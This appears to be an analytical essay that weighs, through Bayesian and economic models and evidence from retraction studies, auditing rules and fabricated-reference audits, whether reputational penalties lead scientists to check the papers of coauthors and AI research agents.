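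Both groups of researchers explain their findings with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Azoulay and colleagues use a version simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose that scientists are either reliable or unreliable, and that readers can't see which. Of 1,000 scientists with a certain reputation, 900 are reliable. Over some period, 1% of the reliable ones and 4% of the unreliable ones have a paper retracted, which makes 9 reliable scientists and 4 unreliable ones. A reader who knows only that a scientist from this group has had a retraction should put the probability that she is reliable at 9/13, or 0.69, down from 0.90 before the retraction.

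In general, let p be the belief that the author is reliable, and let G and B be the retraction rates of reliable and unreliable authors. The new belief is

p′ = pG / (pG + (1 − p)B).

The numerator is the chance that the author is reliable and has a retraction, and the denominator is the chance that the author has a retraction at all. Dividing both by G shows that only the ratio B/G matters, so a retraction can be rare and still be very informative. If both types had retractions equally often, the ratio would be 1 and a retraction should not change anyone's opinion of the author. If reliable authors never had retractions, a single one would reduce an author's reputation to zero.

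The next table shows the new belief for a ratio of 4, as in the example, and for a ratio of 25.

| Belief before the retraction | After, if B/G = 4 | After, if B/G = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

With a ratio of 4, the scientist in the middle row loses the most, 0.30. The respected scientist in the bottom row loses 0.21, because readers are fairly sure of her and attribute much of the event to bad luck. With a ratio of 25, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and she loses 0.64, more than anyone else in the table. This roughly matches what Azoulay and colleagues observed, if readers treat a mistake as weak evidence about a person and misconduct as strong evidence.

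The researchers also found that misconduct made up about the same share of retractions for eminent scientists as for others. If misconduct were the stronger sign of an unreliable scientist, and eminent scientists were more reliable on the whole, that share should have been smaller for eminent scientists. Colleagues may therefore be overreacting to fraud by famous people, or may hear about it more often. The researchers also raise the possibility that the harsh treatment works as a deterrent, since a principal investigator can influence whether the team cheats.

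Jin and colleagues extend the reasoning to two authors. They assume that a paper fails if either author's part is false, and that readers see the failure but not whose part caused it.

In an invented example, reliable authors introduce a serious fault into 1% of their papers and unreliable authors into 10%. Readers are 99% sure that a famous professor is reliable and 50% sure that her postdoctoral researcher is. When their joint paper proves to have a serious fault, readers' confidence in the professor falls from 99% to 98%, while their confidence in the postdoctoral researcher falls from 50% to 16%. If he had written the paper with someone as unknown as himself, confidence in him would have fallen only to 30%, because readers would have had another plausible suspect. This reproduces the reverse Matthew effect without any unfairness by readers, who are making the best guess they can from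 limited information.

### A scientist and an agent

In this model, a research agent resembles a coauthor with a poor record, so a scientist who works with one takes less of the blame when a paper fails. How much less depends on what readers think the scientist's role was. The numbers in this example are also invented.

An AI agent makes a serious error in 30% of its papers. Readers think there is a 5% chance that the scientist who coauthors its papers is unreliable. A journal then retracts one of the papers.

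On one reading, the scientist and the agent are two contributors, and either of them may have caused the fault. A reliable scientist introduces an error of her own into 1% of papers and an unreliable one into 10%. The paper is sound only if both parts are sound, so the chance of a failure is

- 1 − 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.307 with a reliable scientist, and
- 1 − 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.370 with an unreliable one.

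The two are so close that the retraction says almost nothing about her. The suspicion becomes

0.05 × 0.370 / (0.05 × 0.370 + 0.95 × 0.307) ≈ 0.06.

It has risen from 5% to 6%, because nearly all of the blame has gone to the agent. If she had written the paper alone, the same formula would have raised it to 34%.

On the other reading, the agent does the work and the scientist's only job is to catch its errors. A careful scientist misses 10% of them and a careless one misses 90%. A bad paper now gets out only if the agent errs and the scientist misses the error, which happens in

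- 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 of a careful scientist's papers, and
- 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 of a careless one's.

A 5% suspicion of carelessness becomes

0.05 × 0.27 / (0.05 × 0.27 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 0.32.

The same retraction, by the same scientist using the same agent, raises the suspicion to 32% if readers see the scientist as a checker who failed. The difference grows after a second retraction, when the suspicion is 7% if readers see two contributors and 81% if they see a checker who failed again.

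Azoulay and colleagues assume, for illustration, that citations rise exponentially with belief in the author. Under that assumption, the scientist would lose about 1% of her citations after the first retraction on the first reading, and about 24% on the second reading. A 1% penalty is unlikely to make anyone read a proof, though I would not take either figure as a forecast, since the inputs are made up.

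Improving the agent changes the first result but not the second. Suppose its error rate falls from 30% to 3%. Readers who see two contributors now think the agent is less likely to be at fault, so their suspicion of the scientist rises to 14% instead of 6%, as it would if she had an eminent coauthor. Readers who see her as a checker still arrive at 32%, because she missed the error however good the agent is, and the agent's error rate cancels out of the formula.

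The penalty would work as its supporters hope only under the second reading, which also fits ICMJE's rule that humans should review what AI tools produce. But readers don't have to follow that rule when they assign blame, and the evidence from human laboratories is not encouraging. If readers thought of the head of a laboratory mainly as a checker, the head should lose a good deal whenever a junior colleague's mistake got through. But in the data from Jin and colleagues, the most eminent authors lost the least. The losses of established scientists after misconduct fit the second reading better, though some readers may have suspected those scientists of taking part in the fraud.

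Retractions from human laboratories may not predict how readers assign blame for an AI agent's paper, because in those laboratories readers can suspect a junior researcher. If readers learn that a scientist submitted an agent's paper, they may find it odd to blame the software and immediately ask why she didn't check it. Neither group of researchers could observe this, because the retractions they studied predate such agents.

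The type of error probably matters too. The figure of 32% depends on the careful scientist catching nine errors in ten. That is realistic for a nonexistent reference, which anyone can discover by looking it up, but much less so for a wrong sign in the middle of a long proof. If a careful scientist would miss 80% of such errors and a careless one 90%, the suspicion rises from 5% to only about 6%, even among readers who think checking was her whole job. Reasonable readers would therefore punish a scientist for missing what she could easily have found and mostly forgive her for the rest. Concern for her reputation would give her a strong reason to look up the references but much less reason to spend a week on the proof.

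## Whether fear of the penalty makes coauthors check one another

The retraction studies tracked citations, papers and careers, but none recorded whether an author had ever opened a coauthor's data. They therefore provide almost no evidence about the third premise, that the prospect of a loss makes people check. Even if colleagues punish a scientist heavily for a coauthor's fraud, other scientists may not become more careful.

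A proper test would compare how much coauthors check one another in teams with a lot to fear from the penalty and in similar teams with less to fear. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The existing work consists of a survey of how often coauthors check, a good deal of economic theory, and evidence from accountants, who faced a rule change that scientists have not.

### How often coauthors look

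In *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues (2014) surveyed authors about how they had divided the statistical work on 697 articles in six leading psychology journals, and received answers for about half of the articles. They asked who had run the analyses and written up the results, whether someone other than the writer had checked the results in the manuscript, and which authors had access to the data at submission.

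They called this double-checking co-piloting, after the practice in aviation, and found it "quite uncommon". Sharing the data was more common, so a fair number of coauthors could have checked the analysis but did not. The true rate of co-piloting may be even lower, since people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

The researchers also used software to recompute the articles' p-values, which psychologists use to judge whether a result could be due to chance. In 63% of the articles, at least one p-value did not match the test result printed next to it, and in 20% the mismatch might have changed whether a finding counted as significant. Articles with co-piloting did not have detectably fewer of these errors. Perhaps the second person usually read the text without redoing the calculations, which would catch an odd claim but not a mistyped number.

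The survey makes it hard to believe that the penalty, at its present size, produces routine checking in psychology. It doesn't show why checking was rare, or whether it would have been even rarer if coauthors faced no penalty for retractions. The psychology department at the University of Amsterdam recommended that a second person take part in every analysis, rather than relying on researchers' fear for their reputations.

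### Why a shared risk may move nobody

The free-rider problem is a standard reason economists doubt that teams police themselves. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström considered groups that share what they produce when no outsider can see how hard each member works. In an equal partnership of five, each member keeps only 20 of every 100 that their own extra work brings in, so everyone works too little. Holmström showed that no way of dividing the full proceeds among the members solves this. One remedy is an outsider who withholds the reward from the whole group when the result falls short.

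A retraction somewhat resembles that remedy, because it damages each author's reputation rather than splitting one fixed loss among them. But the free-rider problem returns when the authors decide who should check. Suppose that a possible fault in a paper gives each of its five authors an expected loss equivalent to one week's work, and that ruling it out would take two weeks. The check would save the group five weeks, but whoever did it would spend two weeks to save only one of their own, so a self-interested author would not check.

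Even a quick check may not happen. If it took half a day, any of the five coauthors would do it rather than risk the penalty, but each would prefer a colleague to do it and may assume that one already has.

Friendship and embarrassment can help discourage careless work. In *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992), Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear distinguished guilt, which a person feels even when nobody is watching, from shame, which requires that others can see what the person did. A postdoctoral researcher who skips a control experiment may feel guilty, but he has no reason to feel ashamed if his coauthors never look at his notebook. Putting pressure on a colleague takes effort and can sour the relationship, while the whole team shares the benefit. So members may free-ride on the monitoring too, and more so as the team grows.

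### When joint liability leads to checking

The most encouraging precedent is group lending to poor households. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh lent to small groups of villagers who had no collateral, and members who wanted further loans had an interest in seeing the others repay. Joseph Stiglitz explained in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (1990) why this can work. Neighbours can often tell, when a bank can't, whether a borrower has put the money into a safe project or a gamble. A neighbour who must pay part of the debt after a default has a reason to watch. She also takes on a new risk, but Stiglitz found that the gain from better monitoring can outweigh it. Hal Varian analysed similar arrangements in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (1990), in which the person in charge leaves the monitoring to people better placed to do it.

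Joint liability should lead partners to check each other only where they can observe the work and where checking takes little effort compared with what they stand to lose. Villagers can see each other's fields on the way to the market. A researcher has a much harder time seeing what a coauthor did with a microscope in another city, and may lack the training to understand it. In mathematics the whole argument is on the page, but following a long proof can still take weeks.

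*Optimal Culpability in Research Teams* (Dömötör, Maniadis and Tsakas, 2024) models this problem in science. A junior scientist can commit fraud, and a senior scientist can't see whether he has. She can walk away from the paper, sign it unread, or pay for a check. A more accurate check costs more, and even a good one can be wrong. The junior scientist has so little to lose that no punishment the authorities can impose would deter him by itself.

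The senior scientist then checks only if her suspicion is in a middle range. If she thinks fraud is unlikely, she signs without looking because the check isn't worth the effort. If she thinks it very likely, she leaves. Suppose a perfect check would take her five weeks, an honest paper is worth eight weeks of work to her, and a fraudulent one sets her back eight weeks on average, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. The formulas of Dömötör and colleagues then imply that she checks only if she puts the probability of fraud between 40% and 60%.

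Few people would start a project with someone they suspected that strongly. If the loss from a fraudulent paper doubles to sixteen weeks, she starts checking when her suspicion reaches 23%, but she also walks away sooner, at 48%. With a loss of a hundred weeks, she would start checking at about 4%, though the paper doesn't consider losses that large. So a larger penalty encourages checking in this model, but it must be large relative to the time a check takes to affect someone who mostly trusts her coauthor.

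The effect of the penalty also depends on when the senior scientist is liable. If she is liable only for fraud she knew about, then in the model she never checks, because checking could only expose her to liability. The junior scientist knows this and always cheats. If the senior scientist is liable whether or not she knew, and the penalty is heavy enough to make a fraudulent paper worse for her than no paper, she checks some of the time. Some fraud still gets through, and there is always another possible outcome in which neither trusts the other and she refuses to collaborate.

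A smaller penalty for authors who had checked would strengthen the incentive further. Checks can miss faults, and an author has less reason to look for them if colleagues will blame her just as much for one she looked for and missed. Citation losses are poorly suited to this because readers rarely know which authors examined the data, and so can't penalize them less. Readers seem to judge by reputation, and eminent authors lose little whether or not they checked.

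### How harsher punishment can weaken checking

Even if the present penalties are too weak, heavier ones could make matters worse. Lacetera and Zirulia (2011), in *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct*, found that this can happen when people adjust to one another. In their model, an author whose project fails can give up or fake the results. A reader can check the published paper, which takes effort but always exposes a fake.

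Let B be what the author gains from a published paper and g what he loses if a reader exposes it. If readers check a share q of papers, faking a failed project brings him

(1 − q)B − qg

once the paper is in print. If this is positive he always fakes, and readers who know that have good reason to check more. If it is negative he never does, and readers stop checking because they find nothing. The two sides settle where he is indifferent, which gives

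q = B / (B + g).

If the gain and the penalty are both 10, readers check half of the papers. If the authorities raise the penalty to 30, readers check only a quarter, since a smaller risk of exposure is enough to deter the author.

The author fakes just as often as before. Fraud settles at the level where checking is barely worth the reader's effort. That level depends on how much effort checking takes and what readers gain by exposing a fake, not on the author's penalty. Half of the published fakes went undetected before the change, and three quarters go undetected after it.

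This result holds only when checking is worthwhile for readers. Otherwise they never check, and raising the penalty changes nothing. It also assumes that authors and readers judge each other's habits accurately, which is a lot to ask of someone casually reading a journal. Finally, the result concerns fraud. Honest mistakes, such as a wrong sign in a proof, don't become more common when readers check less, unless authors get careless because nobody is checking.

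Lacetera and Zirulia left out coauthors as a source of detection, so their result does not apply directly to coauthors. The model of Dömötör and colleagues does include a coauthor, and its result is similar. When the penalty for the junior scientist goes up, the senior scientist checks less often, and more fraudulent research gets published, along with more honest research. A higher penalty for the senior scientist works better. She also checks less often, but she checks more accurately, and the junior scientist cheats less. This is fairly favorable to the inference about spillover penalties, since such a penalty falls on the person who could have checked.

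Lacetera and Zirulia also considered journal editors who examine some papers before publication. If the editors check too small a share, readers may rely on them and reduce their own checking by more than the editors add. The same thing could plausibly happen inside a team if the senior author and the statistician each trust the other to have checked the data.

### Other ways to avoid the loss

A scientist who fears a spillover penalty has easier options than auditing a colleague, such as choosing her colleagues more carefully. Research on group lending, reviewed by Dömötör and colleagues, suggests that joint liability leads people to pick reliable partners, which keeps bad risks out of the groups. In science, this might reduce the number of faulty papers without anyone checking them. But choosing partners by reputation shuts out newcomers, who don't have one yet, and doesn't prevent mistakes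 by careful people.

A coauthor can also prepare to blame someone else. Jin and colleagues note that leaders in some organisations lose their jobs over failures on their watch, while in others they scapegoat their subordinates. An author who has stayed away from the raw data can truthfully say that a faulty figure was not her part of the work, but she could not use that excuse if she had examined the data and missed the fault.

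A coauthor who discovers a fault in a published paper may keep quiet. Past collaborators lose citations even when they had no part in the affected research, and so had no chance to check it. Hussinger and Pellens infer that scientists have very little incentive to expose a collaborator, because the scandal would damage them too. In their estimates, the least-cited quarter of past collaborators lost 34% of their citations and the next quarter lost 20%, while the most-cited quarter had no statistically significant loss. This makes the inference more worrying, because the people with the most to fear from a scandal are often junior researchers, who are also more likely to have been present when the data went wrong.

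They also found that the loss was no larger when the scandal involved more papers. If that is right, a collaborator gains little by speaking up while only one paper is affected. But their sample contained only cases serious enough for a federal finding of misconduct, so the size of a scandal may matter more in milder cases.

Hussinger and Pellens did not test whether anyone had kept quiet, but they cite a survey of 68 whistleblowers in cases before the US Office of Research Integrity, most of whom reported harm to their careers, health or private lives. Lacetera and Zirulia describe the well-known case of Margot O'Toole, a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1986 she questioned a paper that the Nobel laureate David Baltimore had coauthored, and she gave up her academic career soon afterwards. They write that most of her claims proved correct, but the dispute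 lasted a decade, and in 1996 a federal appeals panel cleared a colleague of Baltimore's whom investigators had accused of misconduct. Someone who reports a suspected fault may therefore suffer for it without settling whether the fault existed.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a 2013 article in *Scientific Reports* by Susan Feng Lu, Jin and others. After a retraction, citations to the authors' prior work fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with matched papers. When the authors had reported the error themselves, the loss disappeared. Authors had reported the fault in 199 of the 634 team papers that Jin and colleagues collected for their later study.

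Taken at face value, this gives authors a good reason to recheck their published work, because they lose few citations if they correct a mistake before anyone else finds it and may lose more if they wait. But authors who report themselves have mostly made honest mistakes, since fraudsters seldom turn themselves in, so part of the difference may come from the kind of fault. Readers may also admire the honesty, which would be a real reward for reporting, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

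The findings about self-reporting and about past collaborators are compatible, because they concern people in different positions. A researcher who finds her own coding error can report it to the journal immediately, but one who suspects that her coauthor invented the data must first accuse him, and he may deny it. A past collaborator who played no part in the paper has nothing of her own to report. The reward for self-reporting therefore probably works best for honest errors in teams that get along, and least well for fraud.

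### Schön's coauthors

The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs claimed spectacular results with transistors made from organic materials. According to Lacetera and Zirulia, he published more than forty articles in 2001 alone, and the work seemed to threaten the whole silicon chip industry. His coauthors had a lot to lose if the work was wrong, and the results were remarkable enough to justify checking.

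In May 2002, Bell Labs management appointed a committee of five scientists, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, to investigate Schön, one of its researchers. That September the committee found misconduct in 16 of 24 allegations, according to the news item *Independent Committee Finds Scientific Misconduct in Investigation of Bell Labs Researcher*. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) notes that no coauthor or other colleague had witnessed any of the most significant physical results. Schön had also deleted nearly all of his original data files.

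Outsiders were the first to question Schön's work. Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct* names Lydia Sohn of Princeton and Paul McEuen of Cornell among them. McEuen had found signs that Schön had substituted some curves for others. A coauthor could have made the same check by comparing curves in the published figures, without asking Schön for anything.

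The committee completely cleared the coauthors of misconduct, since Schön had faked the data without their knowledge. It was harder to judge whether they had met their professional responsibility. Beasley and colleagues wrote that physicists had no clear, widely accepted standard for this, so they had to draw up minimal principles of their own. They rejected the idea that every coauthor answers for the entire paper, because people differ in expertise, seniority and involvement. On that basis, they concluded that the coauthors had mostly met their responsibilities. They had doubts about one case but felt unqualified to settle them while the profession had no agreed standard.

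This is a difficult case for the third premise. Several capable scientists took a large risk with their reputations by putting their names to extraordinary claims, yet they did not ask to watch the key measurements. Trust seems to have mattered more than the risk. Most people don't think of a successful colleague as a possible fraud, so the coauthors probably never calculated the risk. In terms of the model by Dömötör and colleagues, their suspicion was close to zero, and no plausible penalty would have made them check. The inquiry also gave later coauthors little to fear from an official body, since it treated the rules on failing to check as unclear.

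However, one scandal can't show that fear of a penalty never works. When a coauthor asks for the raw data, finds a problem and stops the paper, there is no retraction and usually no public record. Famous frauds are the cases in which checking failed or did not happen. This selection problem affects every study that starts from retracted papers, which is one reason evidence from a profession whose rules changed is useful.

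### Auditors who had to sign

In an audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are sound. Junior staff do most of the detailed work. A senior accountant, the engagement partner, directs them, reviews their work and decides on the opinion. The partner's position is close to that of a scientist who signs work that others carried out. Some countries have changed how publicly the partner answers for the audit.

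Audit reports in Britain carried only the firm's name until 2009, when partners were required to sign in their own names. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared audits before and after the change. Afterwards, companies' profits contained fewer unexplained accounting adjustments, and companies narrowly met earnings targets less often, which can be a sign that managers have manipulated the figures. Auditors also issued more qualified opinions, in which they state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees rose, possibly because partners did more work or because they charged for the added personal risk.

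The United States chose a milder rule. Since early 2017, accounting firms have had to name the partner on a public form filed with the audit regulator, but the partner does not have to sign the audit report personally. Lauren Cunningham, Li and colleagues studied the effect in *What's in a Name?* (2019), using difference-in-differences with several comparison groups. They found little evidence that the rule had improved audits or raised fees.

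Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the rules. Signing a document by hand reminds the partner of his responsibility just before he takes it on, while a clerk can fill in a form weeks later. American partners also faced other pressures, such as regulatory inspections and investor lawsuits, and the company's directors already knew who had led the audit, so publishing the partner's name may have added little.

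The difference could also come from the methods. The British rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful and companies had other reasons to change their accounts. A comparison of the years before and after the rule can easily include some of those effects in its estimate of the signature's effect. The American study was less prone to this problem, but it covered only the first period under a weak rule, when few partners could have suffered publicly from a bad audit. On balance, the evidence suggests that adding a name to a public register does little and that a personal signature may do more, though how much is uncertain.

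Both studies use better accounts as evidence of more careful work, without observing anyone reviewing a file. Conditions were also more favourable to checking than in most laboratories, because an engagement partner can demand every working paper, knows how to read it, and is paid to review it. A coauthor often has none of these advantages. Scientists were also already putting their names on their papers when Veldkamp and colleagues found so little checking, so that finding presumably already reflects any effect of being named.

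## How much a scientist risks by not checking an agent's paper

A scientist who supervises an agent has to find her own time to check its work, unlike a partner at an accounting firm, who is paid to review audit files. The spillover penalty gives her a reason to check if the loss she can expect from not checking outweighs the hours a check would take.

### What one check is worth

A scientist's exposure is the loss she can expect from leaving a paper unchecked. It depends on four quantities:

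- f, the chance that the paper contains a serious fault
- d, the chance that someone finds a published fault and a journal or employer acts on it
- s, the share of the blame that falls on her
- L, the loss that the full blame would bring, measured here in hours of work

Exposure is f × d × s × L. A check removes only part of it, because she will miss some faults. If k is the share of faults that she would catch and c is the time the check takes, checking pays when

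f × k × d × s × L > c.

Suppose one in five of an agent's papers has a serious fault (f = 0.2), and a scientist would catch half of these faults by checking (k = 0.5). One published fault in fifty leads to a sanction (d = 0.02), all the blame falls on her (s = 1), and she loses 4,000 hours, or about two years of work, to each sanction. All these numbers are invented.

Her expected loss is then 16 hours per paper. A check would halve that, saving her 8 hours on average, so it isn't worthwhile for her if it takes 40 hours. She would break even only if d reached 0.1, meaning that one fault in ten led to a sanction.

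A quick look is a much better use of her time. If she could catch a quarter of the faults in one hour, she would save four hours. So even a scientist who cares only about her own losses has a reason to skim the paper, though not to rerun the experiments. A risk-averse scientist might check more, since people often give up more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of a disaster.

### Many papers and one reputation

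Suppose the scientist signs many of the agent's papers but can lose her reputation only once, so she loses 4,000 hours to the first sanction and nothing to later ones. Each unchecked paper has a 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 chance of leading to a sanction, and the chance of at least one sanction from n such papers is 1 − 0.996ⁿ.

| Unchecked papers | Chance of at least one sanction | Expected loss (hours) | Expected loss per paper (hours) | Time to check them all (hours) |
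|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% | 64 | 16 | 160 |
| 50 | 18% | 730 | 15 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 87% | 3,500 | 7 | 20,000 |

The scientist with 500 papers will very probably be sanctioned, but she has less reason to check any one of them than the scientist with four. Checking only one would save her about one hour, compared with eight for the scientist with four, because another paper would probably get her sanctioned anyway. Checking all 500 would take ten years of full-time work and reduce her chance of a sanction only from 87% to 63%, since she misses half of the faults.

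She could also sign fewer papers, but the penalty gives her little reason to do that either. The first unchecked paper adds 16 hours to her expected loss and the five-hundredth adds about two.

Dropping the assumption that she can lose only once would not change the conclusion. If she lost another 4,000 hours with every sanction, her expected loss from 500 papers would be 8,000 hours, and each check would again be worth eight hours, still far below 40.

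Whether the papers fail independently matters more. Papers by the same agent may share a fault, as when two of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts failed because of the same faulty construction. An editor who finds a fault in one paper may also check the author's others. A scientist with hundreds of unchecked papers could then face dozens of retractions at once, which would look like a habit and hurt her much more than a single one. If L grows with the number of unchecked papers, having more papers could strengthen her incentive to check them instead of weakening it.

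A scientist who is already prominent can often survive a single retraction. More than 8,000 of the world's most-cited scientists have at least one, according to Slashdot's *Thousands of Highly Cited Scientists Have At Least One Retraction*, which relays a report on a study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University. However, this count leaves out scientists whose careers collapsed before they could become highly cited.

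### How often a published fault has consequences

The most uncertain term is probably d, because nobody can count hidden faults. Invented references are an exception, since researchers can search millions of papers for them and then see what the publishers did about them.

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published such an audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in about 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, they counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four large databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed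 medical papers have fake citations*.

That leaves about 45 papers, or 1.6%, on which a publisher had acted. This is close to the 2% in the invented example, but some of those actions may have been corrections, which probably do an author little harm.

The same team then audited 500,000 papers in chemistry, physics, materials science, engineering and computer science. The results appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 26 October 2026, and Business News This Week published the university's announcement as *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). The team's software classified 1,135 of the 21.6 million references as fabricated. These were in 619 papers, of which journals had retracted two, or 0.3%. If d is 0.003, the 40-hour check in the example would be worth a little over one hour.

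Both percentages will probably rise, because most of the papers were recent. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that in the biomedical audit, about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retractions usually take about two years, so many of these papers had hardly had time to be retracted. The eventual share could be several times higher, but only if someone looks for the faults.

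The audits also have errors in both directions. When two experts reviewed 400 of the references flagged in the PNAS study, they confirmed 86% as fabricated, so some of the papers that went unpunished contained no fabricated references. Practical Neurology points out that the biomedical team estimated how many flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they had missed. Publishers are unlikely to have acted on many of the ones the software missed.

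Retraction rates are a useful check on these figures. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that journals had retracted about 0.12% of the papers published in 2021. infoDOCKET (2025) quotes about 0.2% for papers from 2022. UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions* describes a National Academies report which says that journals retracted over 5,000 papers in 2025 and that the share of papers retracted has stayed below 0.22% every year. Rates vary between databases, and one publisher withdrawing thousands of papers at once can raise the rate for a whole year.

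These rates correspond to f × d, the chance that a paper is faulty and the fault has consequences. The invented example uses 0.4%, so it already assumes that an agent's paper is two or three times as likely to lead to a sanction as an ordinary paper is to be retracted.

Calculating d requires dividing the retraction rate by the share of papers with a serious fault, which is rarely known. Richardson et al. cite an analysis of more than 20,000 papers from 1995 to 2014, in which 3.8% contained inappropriately duplicated images. If 0.12% of papers like those analyzed are retracted, and every retraction is for a duplicated image, then d is about 3%. The true figure is probably lower, because journals retract papers for many other reasons. The estimate is rough, since the two percentages cover different fields and years, and some duplicated images are harmless slips.

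The chance of getting caught may be higher for paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers in bulk. GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research* estimates that possibly several hundred thousand fake papers were in circulation when journals had retracted about 55,000 papers for all reasons. If 300,000 fakes were still in circulation, journals would have caught at most about 15% of all fakes, even counting every retracted paper as a fake. That upper limit is above the 10% at which the 40-hour check would be worth doing. Papers from one mill often resemble each other, so finding one helps investigators find the rest. The same could happen to a scientist who signs hundreds of papers by one agent.

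Venturini and colleagues also found that the retraction rate doubled about every 5.6 years between 1992 and 2021. Retraction counts alone can't show whether journals were catching a larger share of faulty papers, which would strengthen the incentive to check, or whether scientists were publishing more faulty papers and journals were catching the same share.

The rate also depends heavily on where a paper appears. Jonas Oppenlaender compared publishers in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) and found that their retraction rates differ by a factor of about a hundred. Elsevier's was 3.97 per 10,000 papers and Wiley's 6.21, according to Library Learning Space. Oppenlaender attributes the differences to how publishers look for faults as well as to how much misconduct they receive. If he is right, a scientist can reduce the risk that her unchecked papers will be retracted by choosing a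 journal that rarely investigates.

### Why invented references are the easiest fault to prove

Anyone can search for a reference's title and show that the reference is invented. This takes a minute or two and requires no expertise, raw data or help from the authors. A badly garbled title is one of the few innocent explanations for a failed search. Topaz calls reference fabrication "one of the few integrity problems that can be checked automatically".

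A fault in the data is much harder to prove. Suppose an agent reports an experiment with 200 runs, but its code silently dropped the 40 runs that crashed. The paper may look normal. To find the fault, a reader would need the logs and would have to notice the missing runs. The authors could then reply that excluding failed runs was reasonable, and the editor would have to find an expert to decide.

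Some faults in the evidence can be detected from the paper itself. *Widespread misidentification of scanning electron microscope instruments* describes a partly automated search for papers that name one microscope in the text while the label on their images identifies another. This method works only when the images carry a label. Invented citations are also easier to detect than some other citation faults. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University told Retraction Watch that a bigger problem is AI-generated citations to real papers that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, which nobody can yet detect reliably.

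If publishers have acted on fewer than 2% of papers with invented references, the easiest fault to prove, then d is probably even lower for a fault hidden in data or code. This isn't certain, because d combines the chance that someone finds a fault with the chance that a journal then acts. Invented references are easy to find, but editors disagree about how serious they are, so journals may be more likely to act on a hidden fault once someone finds it.

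Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, partly because this might make authors check their references more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision to retract should depend on how much the reference matters to the results. Topaz agrees with Resnik and considers a correction more proportionate for a paper with one or two incidental fakes. In the biomedical audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. The publisher PLOS does not automatically classify invented references as misconduct, which matters for L because the penalty for misconduct is about twice as large.

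Faked data are harder to discover, but a journal that has proof of them will nearly always want to retract. Mistakes in an analysis are also hard to find, and they often lead only to a correction. *Corrections and Retractions NAS remarks* (Cohen, 2025) lists only a handful of retractions in several sociology journals since 2000. One was for a coding error that other people had discovered, and the journal republished the corrected paper under the same title. Two papers in the *American Sociological Review* also had coding errors that changed their results, but their authors had found the errors themselves, and the journal only corrected the papers.

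Honest mistakes seem to lead to few retractions. They accounted for roughly 6% of retractions over a decade, according to The Conversation's *The ‘publish or perish’ mentality is fuelling research paper retractions*. If that share holds and journals retract 0.2% of papers, about one paper in 8,000 is retracted for an honest mistake. If one paper in twenty contains a serious honest mistake, which is a guess, then d for such mistakes is about 0.2%. Honest mistakes make up a much larger share in other counts (114 of the 293 biomedical papers that Mongeon and Larivière studied), which would make d about 1.6%. Either way, the 40-hour check in the example would be worth less than seven hours.

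The conclusion is different for the references, because checking them is quick. Topaz and colleagues asked 26 language models for medical references, and the models invented 55% of them, according to a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Suppose that half of the papers with model-supplied references contain an invented one, that a scientist would catch nine in ten of these, and that the chance of consequences is 1.6%. The journal would probably just correct the paper, so the loss might be only 400 hours. Even then, checking is worth about three hours, enough time to look up a fairly long list.

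By this calculation, authors who let a model supply their references should have checked them, and thousands did not. Topaz thinks many of the invented references were honest mistakes by people who never verified what the AI tool gave them. Perhaps they did not know how often models invent references, in which case no penalty could have influenced them. The audits cannot count the authors who did check, because they found no invented references in those authors' papers.

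### What a publication is worth

The remaining terms are no easier to estimate. The guess for f lies between two figures from OpenAI's work in mathematics. Up to half of its First Proof attempts may have been wrong. OpenAI withdrew or revised only about 2% of its 722 later manuscripts within a day, but hardly anyone had read most of them by then.

For k, even an expert who checks carefully can miss a simple fault. Topaz began the audits after an AI tool he used to polish a commentary added a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had checked all the references because he knew about the problem. A journal editor found the one he had missed. A scientist who supervises an agent may do worse when checking a long proof or a large body of code.

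The scientist's share of the blame, s, is close to 1 if readers think she was responsible for checking the paper and failed, and close to 0 if they blame the agent.

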